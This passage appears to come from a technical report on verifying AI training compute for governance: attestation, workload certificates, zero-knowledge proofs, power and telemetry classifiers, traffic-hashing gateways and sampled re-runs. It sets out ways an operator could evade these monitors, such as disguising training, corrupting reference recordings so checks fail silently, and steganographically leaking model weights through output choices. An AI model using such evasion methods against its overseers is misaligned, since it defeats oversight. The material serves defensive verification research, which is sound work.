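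The real overhead for job 48213 could be much higher, because the job runs on 512 machines and the benchmark used one. In large clusters, network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. In one of their tests, encrypted copies from CPU to GPU ran about 15 times slower than unencrypted ones. They didn't measure jobs that span several machines. They expect that a new standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines will let data bypass the CPU again, but it needs hardware and drivers that weren't yet available for their system. So Ansari's wider conclusion that this technology isn't ready to attest a full frontier training run still seems right.

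### What a hash leaves open

A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe its behaviour. To find out what a program does, the auditor has to read it or rely on someone who has. If a programmer changes a single comment, the hash changes and someone has to review the code again. A tenant that runs thousands of experiments will produce thousands of hashes, and nobody will review the code behind most of them.

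The same code can also do different work when it is given different arguments. Suppose the example tenant's training script takes the number of tokens as an argument. A run on 18 trillion tokens produces the declared model and stays below the EU threshold, while a run on 24 trillion crosses it. The script's hash is the same for both runs.

This is why the payload hash also covers the settings, but the data and starting weights matter too. The agent can hash a starting checkpoint the same way as the code. A dataset of many terabytes is less convenient to hash this way, so the agent would use a Merkle tree. It would hash the data in blocks, then hash those hashes together in pairs until only one remains, called the root. The tenant can later show that a block belongs to the dataset by revealing only that block and a few hashes.

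Programs that accept instructions after they start are the hardest to attest. On a Ray cluster, the agent would have to be part of Ray and measure each task. Even an ordinary data file can contain instructions if the program interprets it as code.

An auditor could review less code by approving one general training program that records the model's size, the number of tokens and the hashes of its checkpoints. Attestation would then show that the approved program had produced the record. The tenant could still write its own code for experiments, but the auditor would treat those hours as less certain.

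### Certificates for whole workloads

Baker and colleagues take this idea further with hardware-backed workload certificates. A certificate would link a trained model to the code and data that produced it, or a piece of generated text to the model and input behind it. The scheme requires secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. It would work as follows:

1. When the tenant loads a workload, it declares whether this is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
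2. The system software checks the declaration against the code or the chips' activity. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights.
3. The software signs a certificate. It can also sign a log of the activity, which the auditor tests later on hardware that both sides trust.
4. The chips keep a permanent count of the certificates they have issued, so the tenant can't quietly delete one.

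The count would expose the six training jobs that the example tenant could leave out of its log. Baker and colleagues also suggest recording the GPU-hours in each certificate and comparing the sum with the cluster's total. A stricter version would limit a chip's functions until someone confirmed receipt of its certificates.

According to Baker and colleagues, developers have released a limited open-source version of workload certificates, but the full scheme is still a proposal. One unsolved problem is recognising weights and data when a tenant disguises them, for example by encoding a trained model in harmless-looking output. A tenant could also connect chips that issue certificates to chips that don't, so the chips would have to check one another.

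Security is the other obstacle. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues think that, in the worst case, reliable certificates might require replacing millions of AI chips.

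These weaknesses matter most when the operator is also the developer. Such an operator has physical access to the machines and months to tamper with them, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package. Baker and colleagues propose adding random inspections and tamper-evident cameras. Attestation is much more convincing for an ordinary cloud tenant, who never touches the hardware.

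### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a declared training procedure turned a particular dataset into a particular model, while keeping the procedure, data and model secret. The auditor would check the proof mathematically and wouldn't have to trust the chip's signing keys.

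Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review existing proof systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint from June 2026. One system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model of that size. A frontier run has millions of steps on a much larger model. They attribute to Baker and colleagues an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Existing proofs also use exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs round their results, so a proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

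Their own design proves only a sample of steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash intermediate results at every step and publish the hashes. Separate devices hash the traffic between nodes, so that the developer can't invent a run that never happened.
3. The auditor picks a step. The developer loads the stored weights for that step, runs it again and proves that the results match the published hashes and the declared procedure.

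Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, not including the cost of generating the proofs. Most of the overhead comes from forcing the GPUs to produce exactly the same result each time, which adds 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The overhead could be much larger for tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer of a model between GPUs. With current software, making its communication repeatable reduces bandwidth by 64–89%, and someone would have to write a replacement. For a model with 405 billion parameters, storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster large enough to train it.

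Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. Most of their overhead figures are estimates, so the single-digit overhead is more a target than a finding. The design covers the pre-training of dense models but not yet mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which a developer may use for a frontier model.

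The example tenant's declared model is dense, so a finished version of the system might verify its 18 training jobs. But a valid proof for those jobs would cover only 15% of the GPU-hours, so the tenant could still have trained another model on the nodes it declared as serving users.

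## Telling training from other work by telemetry and power draw

A provider can't read the code on a tenant's nodes, but it can measure their power draw and how busy their chips are. Training usually produces a different pattern in these measurements from other work. If nodes that the tenant recorded as serving users show the training pattern for three days, the auditor has good reason to question the record.

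### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training requires a backward pass and a weight update in addition to the forward pass used in inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, and that a tenant can't avoid this by disguising the work. The argument is sound but of limited use to a provider, who doesn't know how many tokens the tenant processed. A GPU that ran at full power for an hour may have trained a model on some number of tokens or run inference on three times as many.

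The timing of the phases is more useful. During the update, the GPU mostly moves data to and from its memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update distinguishes training more clearly than anything else. When many GPUs train together, they also exchange results in every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second, in which power draw falls by roughly 30% during the exchange.

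A GPU serves a user in two phases. It first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic and is called prefill. It then generates the answer token by token, which is called decode and depends mainly on memory speed. Prefill closely resembles the forward pass of training, so a single reading often can't distinguish the two. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 difficult cases of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. They therefore built their detector around how the readings change over time.

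### Short windows for each slot

Readings averaged over a whole reservation would be of little use when jobs are assigned late. The example tenant trains on 512 of its 2,048 nodes for 54 of the 90 days, while the other nodes run thousands of jobs. The provider has to split each GPU's readings into short windows and classify each window separately, and can then compare the results with the assignment records. Job 48213 held 4,096 GPUs for 72 hours, so nearly every window from those GPUs should look like training until 06:00 on 25 March, and later windows should match whatever payload came next.

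Short windows are good enough. Rahman and Tajdari tested windows from five seconds to two minutes long. Accuracy was 98.15% at five seconds and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% from 15 seconds onwards. A window that spans the end of one payload and the start of another will still be hard to interpret, so the provider should discard windows around each payload change in the log.

### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

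One way to build a detector is to record many workloads, label each as training or something else, and let an algorithm find the differences. Rahman and Tajdari used random forests, each made of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to a window of the recording and votes on the answer. One forest decides whether the work is AI at all, and a second decides whether the AI work is training. The second forest doesn't receive the absolute levels of power or memory use, so a tenant can't evade detection just by matching the levels of an ordinary inference job.

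Rahman and Tajdari took their readings from NVML, NVIDIA's standard management software, which can report on a GPU without measurably slowing it down. They read nine counters once a second: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and memory were, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations and video rendering. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

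The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised jobs on a GPU model missing from its training data, as long as that data covered the other eight models. A provider could therefore probably keep using it after buying new chips.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% still produces many false positives on a large cluster. While the example tenant's declared training is running, 12,288 GPUs do other work, and about 376 of them would wrongly appear to be training at any moment. Each of the six jobs that the tenant could have left out of its log would add 4,096 GPUs to this number, which would be hard to overlook. The same amount of training spread over 800 GPUs for all 90 days would be much less noticeable.

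Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on unfamiliar disguises. They took 20 families of disguise, trained the classifier on 19 at a time, and tested it on the one left out. It recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, which they attribute partly to the traffic between the GPUs. On five of the single-GPU families it recognised less than 90%, and on the hardest only 43%. The multi-GPU result is encouraging, since a run near 10^25 FLOP needs hundreds of GPUs. However, the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the disguises did not include specially written low-level GPU code.

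Gargiulo and Kulp measured an H200's power supply directly with a probe clamped around its cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The probe took ten million samples per second, but accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256, so a provider could use cheaper equipment.

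Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training. When the classifier was trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises. The exception was a light form of fine-tuning diluted with other work, which it caught 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. The classifier summarises all five seconds of a recording at once, so a very short update barely changes the summary. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that checks only for the dip in power during an update, and detection rose to at least 98%. They wrote this rule after seeing which disguise was hardest to detect, so it may work less well against new disguises.

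The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. Rahman and Tajdari think such slowdowns make hiding uneconomic for a frontier model. That may be right for someone who has to hide an entire run, but the example tenant only has to hide 1.7 million GPU-hours. With the slowdown, it would need 2.4–5.5 million, or 7–16% of its reservation. It has enough, because it didn't declare about 30 million of its GPU-hours as training.

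### A signature check on the declared work

The other design doesn't need examples of training. The auditor records what the declared work looks like and treats anything else as suspicious. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this approach, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested it on one H200. The check works as follows:

1. The auditor records the GPU's supply current while it runs each declared workload.
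2. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns from these recordings. It splits the data at random again and again, and a window that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high score for being unusual.
3. The auditor records declared work again on another day and sets a threshold that only 5% of the new windows exceed.
4. From then on, the monitor scores a five-second window every second. It raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

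Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows under each of five kinds of disguise, although it had learned from none of them. For a more realistic test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in a day of declared inference. By Kimpson's count, the monitor caught them all, including 47 that began when an alarm was already on. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, and the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

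A classifier built from labelled examples of training on the same GPU also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three alarms in 28 minutes of declared decode, where the signature check raised none. Classifiers built from other people's recordings did worse. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data. The version built with examples of disguised training labelled all his prefill as training, and the version built without them completely missed one of his disguised runs. An auditor using a classifier built from someone else's recordings would have trouble predicting which of these mistakes it would make.

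An alarm from the signature check, though, shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which may not be training. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also went off for a job that performed the steps of training but discarded every update.

The auditor also needs a recording of every declared workload. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged all prefill work. A tenant with thousands of different experiments can't supply every recording in advance, because most of the experiments haven't been written yet, so the auditor would still need a classifier for them. The method is far more practical for nodes that serve users, since the same serving program may run for months. The auditor could store one recording for each approved payload hash and use the assignment log to decide which recording applies to a slot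 at a given time.

Frequent job changes may cause some false alarms. Across five recordings of decode, the check flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first window after the job started. A single flagged window doesn't trigger an alarm under the three-out-of-five rule. But larger models take longer to load, and nobody has measured how that would affect the monitor.

### When the reference recording is wrong

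Kimpson calls the recordings from steps 1 and 3 the reference. If the reference is faulty, the check can fail loudly, meaning the monitor raises alarms on honest work and the auditor notices the problem. It can also fail silently, meaning the monitor misses hidden training but, like a working monitor, raises no alarms on honest work.

An auditor can test for silent failure by running a known training job as a positive control and checking that the alarm goes off. The table shows what happened when Kimpson changed the reference.

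| Problem with the reference | Declared work | Hidden training | Does ordinary training as a control reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling and prefill missing from both sets of recordings | Alarm on 99.97% of the time while idle | Flagged, but lost among the other alarms | No need, since the failure is loud |
| Idling missing from step 1 but present in step 3 | No alarms | All 188 episodes missed | Yes, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the control |
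| Training mixed into step 3, at about 5% of the windows | Fewer windows flagged | The disguise closest to honest work missed | No, the monitor still flagged over 99% of the control |
| Training mixed into step 1, at 7% of the windows | No increase in flagged windows | Full fine-tuning missed | Only if the control is similar to the training in the reference |

The silent failures in step 3 result from how the threshold is set. It is the score that 5% of the windows exceed. If more than 5% of the windows contain something unfamiliar, the threshold rises to the scores of those windows, and hidden training with a lower score goes undetected. If training is present in step 1, the algorithm instead learns to treat it as normal.

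In Kimpson's experiment, just 18 windows (90 seconds) of training in step 3 were enough to hide the most difficult disguise. Ordinary training scored so much higher that the monitor still flagged it, so an auditor who used only ordinary training as a control would have wrongly concluded that the monitor was working. A good control has to resemble the declared work as closely as the disguise it represents. An auditor therefore needs examples of hidden training to test the check, even though the check can work without them.

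Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. A reference built from about four minutes of one job flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% during the rest of that job. In a cloud, the tenant would have to run its real serving program while the auditor records it. Attestation could confirm that the program's hash matches the declared one and that nothing else was running.

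### From one GPU to a cluster

At one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, the example cluster of 16,384 GPUs would raise about 1,860 alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to investigate, 310 people would have to be investigating at all times.

The calculation only illustrates the problem, because a single alarm is too little data for a reliable rate. That alarm occurred while the GPU was idle, as it was for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm during declared decode, but such a short test is consistent with a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour per GPU, which would mean more than 100,000 an hour on the cluster. Larger models and real users might produce quite different rates. GPUs working on the same job would probably raise many of their alarms together, so the number of separate incidents could be much lower.

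An auditor can reduce the load by waiting until evidence has accumulated over many windows. Kimpson and colleagues used such a method on simulated power readings for a whole data centre. Their detector searches for the one-second rhythm of training. This rhythm speeds up and slows down slightly, for instance when a GPU overheats, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector instead measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second in successive short frames, then finds the path through the frames that follows the strongest frequency with the fewest jumps. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows.

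To judge a longer period, they give each window a value p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. They convert it into

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the e-values of successive windows together. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 gives e = 0.71 and lowers the product. A window with p = 0.01 gives e = 5, so five such windows in a row raise the product to 3,125. The alarm goes off at 1,000. If there is no training, e averages 1, and the product has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the auditor watches. This guarantee requires that false signals in different windows be independent of each other.

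The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. Nearly all the runs it missed looked so much like inference that watching for longer would not have helped. In a small experiment, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% more compute.

An auditor could run the same kind of test on each entry in the assignment log, using whichever detector suits the slot. A million entries would then produce at most about 1,000 false alarms over the 90 days, or 11 a day, down from 1,860 an hour. This limit assumes the errors are independent, and some won't be. Kimpson and colleagues point out that bulk inference can repeat in a training-like cycle. A job like that could look suspicious in every window, and the product would rise as it does for real training.

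A single meter for the whole building can cover thousands of GPUs. It has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, since averaging over a full second smooths away a one-second rhythm. But the example tenant's declared training would set off such a meter on 54 days out of 90, so to find undeclared training on other nodes, the provider would need meters on individual racks or nodes. Power-smoothing equipment between the chips and the meter, which a data centre may have for the electricity grid's sake, could also erase the rhythm. All these results come from simulations, because measurements from real facilities of this size are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues also had to design the model of inference themselves.

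### Readings from a machine the auditor doesn't trust

A cloud provider can usually read the GPU counters from software that its tenant doesn't control. But an operator that is also the developer can forge the readings or replay those from a harmless job. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even an H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use.

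Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on hardware that doesn't yet exist in the required form. It would have to read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter, then use a key built into the chip to sign the readings together with a fresh random number from the auditor. The monitoring software needs attestation too, because an operator could otherwise replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference. A signature would prove where and when the readings were taken, but the classifier could still mislabel the workload.

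Power measurements from outside the chip are a useful check on the GPU's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug on a desktop computer and found that the two broadly agreed. But during some disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. The GPU counters didn't show this extra draw. A provider that already measures each node's power could look for it.

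Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not use the counters, but each GPU would need its own probe, or 16,384 for the example cluster, and somebody would have to protect them all from tampering. This might be feasible for a provider that owns the building, but a foreign inspector would need access to every machine and probably a permanent presence on site.

Monfared and colleagues propose testing the GPU remotely by giving it work. In one version, the auditor sends a stream of puzzles and treats slow answers as a sign that the GPU is busy with something else. In another, the auditor fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and asks for a hash of it at unpredictable times. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late, a delay that is easy to detect.

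These tests show that a GPU is occupied, but can't identify training. Monfared and colleagues tried them only with inference as the competing work, and there are no figures for false alarms or missed cases. The puzzles also slow legitimate work, and the memory test takes up most of the memory a large model would need. The tests seem best suited to checking slots that the operator reports as idle, where there is no legitimate work to disturb.

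### Whether the tenant knows the detector

The designers of two of the families of disguise had studied the classifier, which recognised 87% of the training in one family and 43% in the other, its lowest rate. Rahman and Tajdari call designing disguises with this knowledge a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Kimpson and colleagues consider such knowledge less unusual, and assume from the start that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification.

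It seems wiser to assume that the tenant knows how the detector works and to keep secret only the details of each audit, such as which slots the auditor will examine closely. A cloud provider has some chance of keeping its detector secret, as banks do with their fraud checks, and it can retrain the detector often. But Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier, so any tenant can practise evading it. A tenant accused of hiding a training run will also want to know how the provider reached that conclusion, and rival governments would probably insist on inspecting the detector before signing an agreement that relied on it.

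On that assumption, 43% is not the worst case, because Rahman and Tajdari measured it after retraining the classifier on other disguises of the same sort. The classifier that the evaders had studied caught as little as 6% of the training under one disguise. Detection rose to 100% once the researchers added examples of that disguise, so the result depends heavily on whether the evaders or the researchers adapted last.

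A provider can store the readings and run an improved classifier on them later if someone discovers a new way to disguise training. By then, the tenant can no longer change how its jobs behaved. Reading nine counters every second on 16,384 GPUs for 90 days produces about 1.1 trillion numbers, which fit in a few terabytes. Stored readings wouldn't help if a disguise left no trace in them, as may be true of the runs that Kimpson and colleagues failed to detect.

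The signature check hasn't been tested against an opponent who adapts to it. Kimpson's disguises were fixed in advance and didn't include the diluted fine-tuning that both classifiers performed worst on.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Even a perfect detector of training would leave the auditor with difficult cases, because much legitimate work involves some training. The example tenant's experiments probably include many small runs that don't count towards any model's total. A classifier would correctly label them as training, but the label wouldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues see the same difficulty with permitted fine-tuning, which also triggers their detector. The number of GPUs that appear to be training at the same time would help the auditor judge the size of a run, since a few scattered experiments look different from 800 GPUs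 training together for weeks.

Declared training also undermines the signature check. If the auditor includes a permitted fine-tuning job in the reference recording, the algorithm learns that training is normal on that node, just as it does when a dishonest operator secretly runs training during the recording. The check is therefore best reserved for nodes where no training is permitted.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify because it is mostly inference, with only occasional weight updates. If generation and updates run on the same GPUs, a job that nobody has tried to disguise may look much like the diluted training that the classifiers struggled to recognise. If they run on separate GPUs, most of the nodes may never show any training. None of the experiments above lists reinforcement learning as a workload, so nobody knows how often these detectors would misclassify it.

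A correct label may also mislead the auditor about how much compute counts toward a model's total. In the earlier example of a developer that generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, text generation made up about 77% of the compute that counted. A perfect classifier would label all of that generation as inference. The auditor would have to learn what the developer did with the text to know that it counted.

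## Checking for undeclared work by network capture and re-running samples

To learn that, the auditor has to examine the work itself. This is hardest when the cluster's operator is also the developer and controls all the logs and meters. But it can't easily use its results elsewhere without sending them out through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose fingerprinting everything that passes through those cables and checking random parts of it later:

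1. A device on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world hashes the traffic in both directions. The auditor receives only the hashes and notes when each one arrived.
2. The operator stores the traffic and keeps an index of which payload sent or received each part.
3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator can't offer different data, because its hash wouldn't match.
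4. The operator sends the data to a facility that both sides trust, together with the program and inputs that supposedly produced it. The facility re-runs the program and reports whether the output matches.

If enough challenges succeed, the auditor can argue that the declared work kept the cluster too busy for much else.

Cankaya and colleagues leave the facility's design to others. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster whose chips the auditor supplies and operates, in a building where the operator controls what information leaves. The auditor could then trust the test results, and the operator could make sure nobody steals its model.

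### How the gateway works

Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. Cankaya and colleagues place their gateway just behind that server, where it can hash readable data. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the operator has to store the keys.

The gateway also keeps operators from hiding messages in network traffic. Network software picks some numbers arbitrarily, such as the port number that identifies a connection. An operator could send one secret bit per connection by choosing port 5000 or 5001, and no re-run would reveal it. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry a message.

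Neither side may choose the random numbers, because it could use them to send messages. Each side's machine first commits to a number, then both machines reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is random.

The two sides never have to trust the same processor, which avoids the problem that hidden flaws in complex chips posed for attestation. The auditor trusts the chip that computes the hashes, but the operator may suspect that it also sends out other data. A passive splitter, an optical part that divides the light in a fibre, therefore gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the auditor, and the operator checks it against hashes it computes itself. The operator also controls when the hashes are sent, in case the chip leaks information through their timing. A second splitter lets the auditor check that the hashes arrive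 unaltered.

Someone who has the hash of a very short text can find the text by guessing, as with short log fields. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single Bitcoin-mining chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. The operator can prevent this by sending ten tokens at a time or by having the gateway hash a hundred packets together.

Storing the captured traffic is affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. If every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends about 1,260 petabytes a year. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would send about 51 petabytes in 90 days, which would fit on roughly 1,800 hard drives costing €900,000 in total.

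Nobody has tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, because stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components.

### What can happen behind the gateway

The gateway makes it hard to get results out unnoticed, but it doesn't stop or detect the computation. Suppose the operator of the example cluster runs six undeclared three-day training jobs. The GPUs exchange all their intermediate results inside the building, so the gateway records nothing unusual.

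The operator may be caught when it uses the undeclared model. Copying out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would create 140 gigabytes of outgoing traffic that the operator would have to explain. If it serves users with the undeclared model, the declared model will give different answers when samples are re-run in the facility. But the operator could use the undeclared model inside the cluster to write training data for the declared one. Only the declared model's answers would then leave the building, and they would pass the re-run.

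An operator could also hide the weights in ordinary answers. Re-runs don't reproduce the original results perfectly, so the facility has to accept small deviations, and the operator can choose among the acceptable outputs to encode the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. If 12,288 GPUs in the example cluster each served users at 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 2.5 million bits a second and send out the 140 gigabytes in a little over five days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak. Cutting answers short and blaming hardware faults would leak only about a thousand bits a day from 200,000 GPUs.

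The design also assumes that inspectors have ruled out radio transmitters, signals through power lines and undeclared cables. It offers no protection against a second, undeclared data centre.

### How many records to challenge

Call a record false if the declared work wouldn't reproduce it, and let p be the share of false records. A random challenge hits an honest record with probability 1 − p. If the auditor makes k independent challenges, all of them hit honest records with probability (1 − p)^k. The auditor therefore finds at least one false record with probability

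1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of the records are false and the auditor makes 3,200 challenges. The chance that every challenge misses the false records is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the auditor finds at least one with about 96% probability. This probability depends on the fraction of records that are false, p, and not on the total number of records, so a cluster with a thousand times more traffic needs no more challenges for the same p. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3/p challenges.

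The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which records the auditor will choose. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, apply the same formula to segments of a training run. They draw the segments using a random value that doesn't exist until the trainer has committed its checkpoints, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The draws also have to stay hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run. Otherwise, a trainer who knows the auditor has used up its draws can fabricate the rest of the run.

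Records must also be complete, because an auditor can't sample work that was never recorded. The gateway ensures this for traffic that crosses the boundary. For work that stays inside, the auditor needs a log that accounts for every GPU-hour.

Finally, re-running a false record has to expose it. If it does so only half the time, 3,200 challenges detect a 0.1% rate of false records with 80% probability instead of 96%. Honest records can also fail their re-runs. If 0.1% of them do, 3,200 challenges produce about three failures, as many as an auditor would expect if 0.1% of the records were false.

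With late binding, job sizes vary enormously, so sampling the operator's log by GPU-hour is much better than sampling it by entry. Suppose the log has a million entries, six of which disguise undeclared jobs as serving users, and those jobs used 5% of all GPU-hours. An auditor who draws 3,200 entries at random has about a 2% chance of picking at least one of the six. If the auditor instead draws random GPU-hours and challenges the entry that covers each one, 59 draws are enough for a 95% chance.

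### What the operator has to commit when it assigns a job

On a cluster that serves only one model, the auditor knows which program to re-run. When jobs are assigned late, a hash of the network traffic at a given time could come from any program the scheduler had started by then. The operator therefore has to send the auditor a hash of the assignment record when the scheduler assigns the job, not after the auditor's challenge.

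For a re-run, the record needs more than the payload hash, starting checkpoint and attempt number that it already holds. It should also include:

- the data and the order in which the job will read it;
- the seeds from which the program generates random numbers;
- the GPU model, the software versions and the way the job is divided among GPUs;
- the job's place in the sequence, including any earlier job whose output it uses.

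The sequence matters most for programs such as Ray, where one task often takes its input from another. If the operator has committed the output of task 899, the facility can start its re-run at task 900. Otherwise it may have to re-run the whole chain.

User requests and code that a running job downloads from outside arrive after the job has started, so the operator can't commit to them in advance, but the gateway hashes them on arrival. Code already on the cluster's own storage doesn't cross the gateway, so the gateway doesn't hash it.

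A hash may also cover the output of several jobs. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time, and two answers take 120 and 70 packets. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. If different payloads produced the two answers, the facility has to re-run both payloads to check that hash. Hashing fewer packets together reduces this extra work but produces more hashes to store.

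### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. If the computer adds the last two first, it rounds −65,503 back to −65,504, and the total is 0. Different GPUs add in different orders. The same short multiplication gave 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

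For inference, Baker and colleagues list six causes of differing results, each with a remedy:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The program chooses tokens at random | Record the random seeds |
| In some mixture-of-experts models, the parameters used for one text depend on the other texts in the batch | Re-run the whole batch |
| Sums round differently in a different order | Calculate with integers, which are exact, or fix the order |
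| A sum that exceeds the largest number stops there | Let it wrap around instead |
| The two sides' software rounds differently | Agree on one rounding rule |
| A hardware fault changes a number | Repeat the calculation |

Training is harder to check by re-running, since developers normally use floating-point formats and every small difference carries over into the next step. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes training runs that started from the same base model, used the same seed and were split across GPUs in the same way, but didn't produce identical weights. The seed fixed only the order of the data, not the backward pass through attention or how the GPUs combined their results.

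The operator can use software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it runs somewhat slower. Cankaya and colleagues point to programs that DeepSeek released in 2026 for a large mixture-of-experts model, supposedly with little slowdown. If such software became standard, it would also prevent most of the leakage through model outputs.

Alternatively, the facility can imitate the original GPU. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add, and wrote software that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on a CPU. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit in all their tests, including on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The operator doesn't have to change its programs. But the software covers only matrix multiplication within one GPU, so the order in which thousands of GPUs combine their results still has to come from the operator's records. Because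 a CPU is far slower than a GPU, the method seems better suited to settling disputes than to re-running hours of training.

A third option is to tolerate small differences. Nguyen and colleagues re-run a segment from its saved checkpoint and measure how far the result is from the committed weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The verifier sets the tolerance by re-running segments of its own honest training. The full system, which also tests statistics of the run, rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. The networks tested had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so the right tolerance for a frontier model is unknown. Badash and colleagues warn that tolerances in general have no formal guarantee and that a dishonest provider might exploit them.

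### What re-running costs

About nine of the 59 random GPU-hours would fall in the declared training, which takes up 15% of the reservation. Re-running one GPU's share of a training job alone would make little sense, so the facility would re-run the full hour on all 4,096 GPUs. Nine such hours come to about 37,000 GPU-hours, and the other 50 draws would add little if they fell on small serving jobs. The total would then be about 0.1% of the reservation.

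The facility would need 4,096 GPUs to re-run a sample at the original speed. With 512, each hour of training would take eight hours to re-run, and the software would have to imitate how the work was originally divided among GPUs to get the same rounding. The operator would also have to save a checkpoint every hour. At about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimiser's working data, each checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.1 terabytes, and 54 days of hourly checkpoints take 1.5 petabytes.

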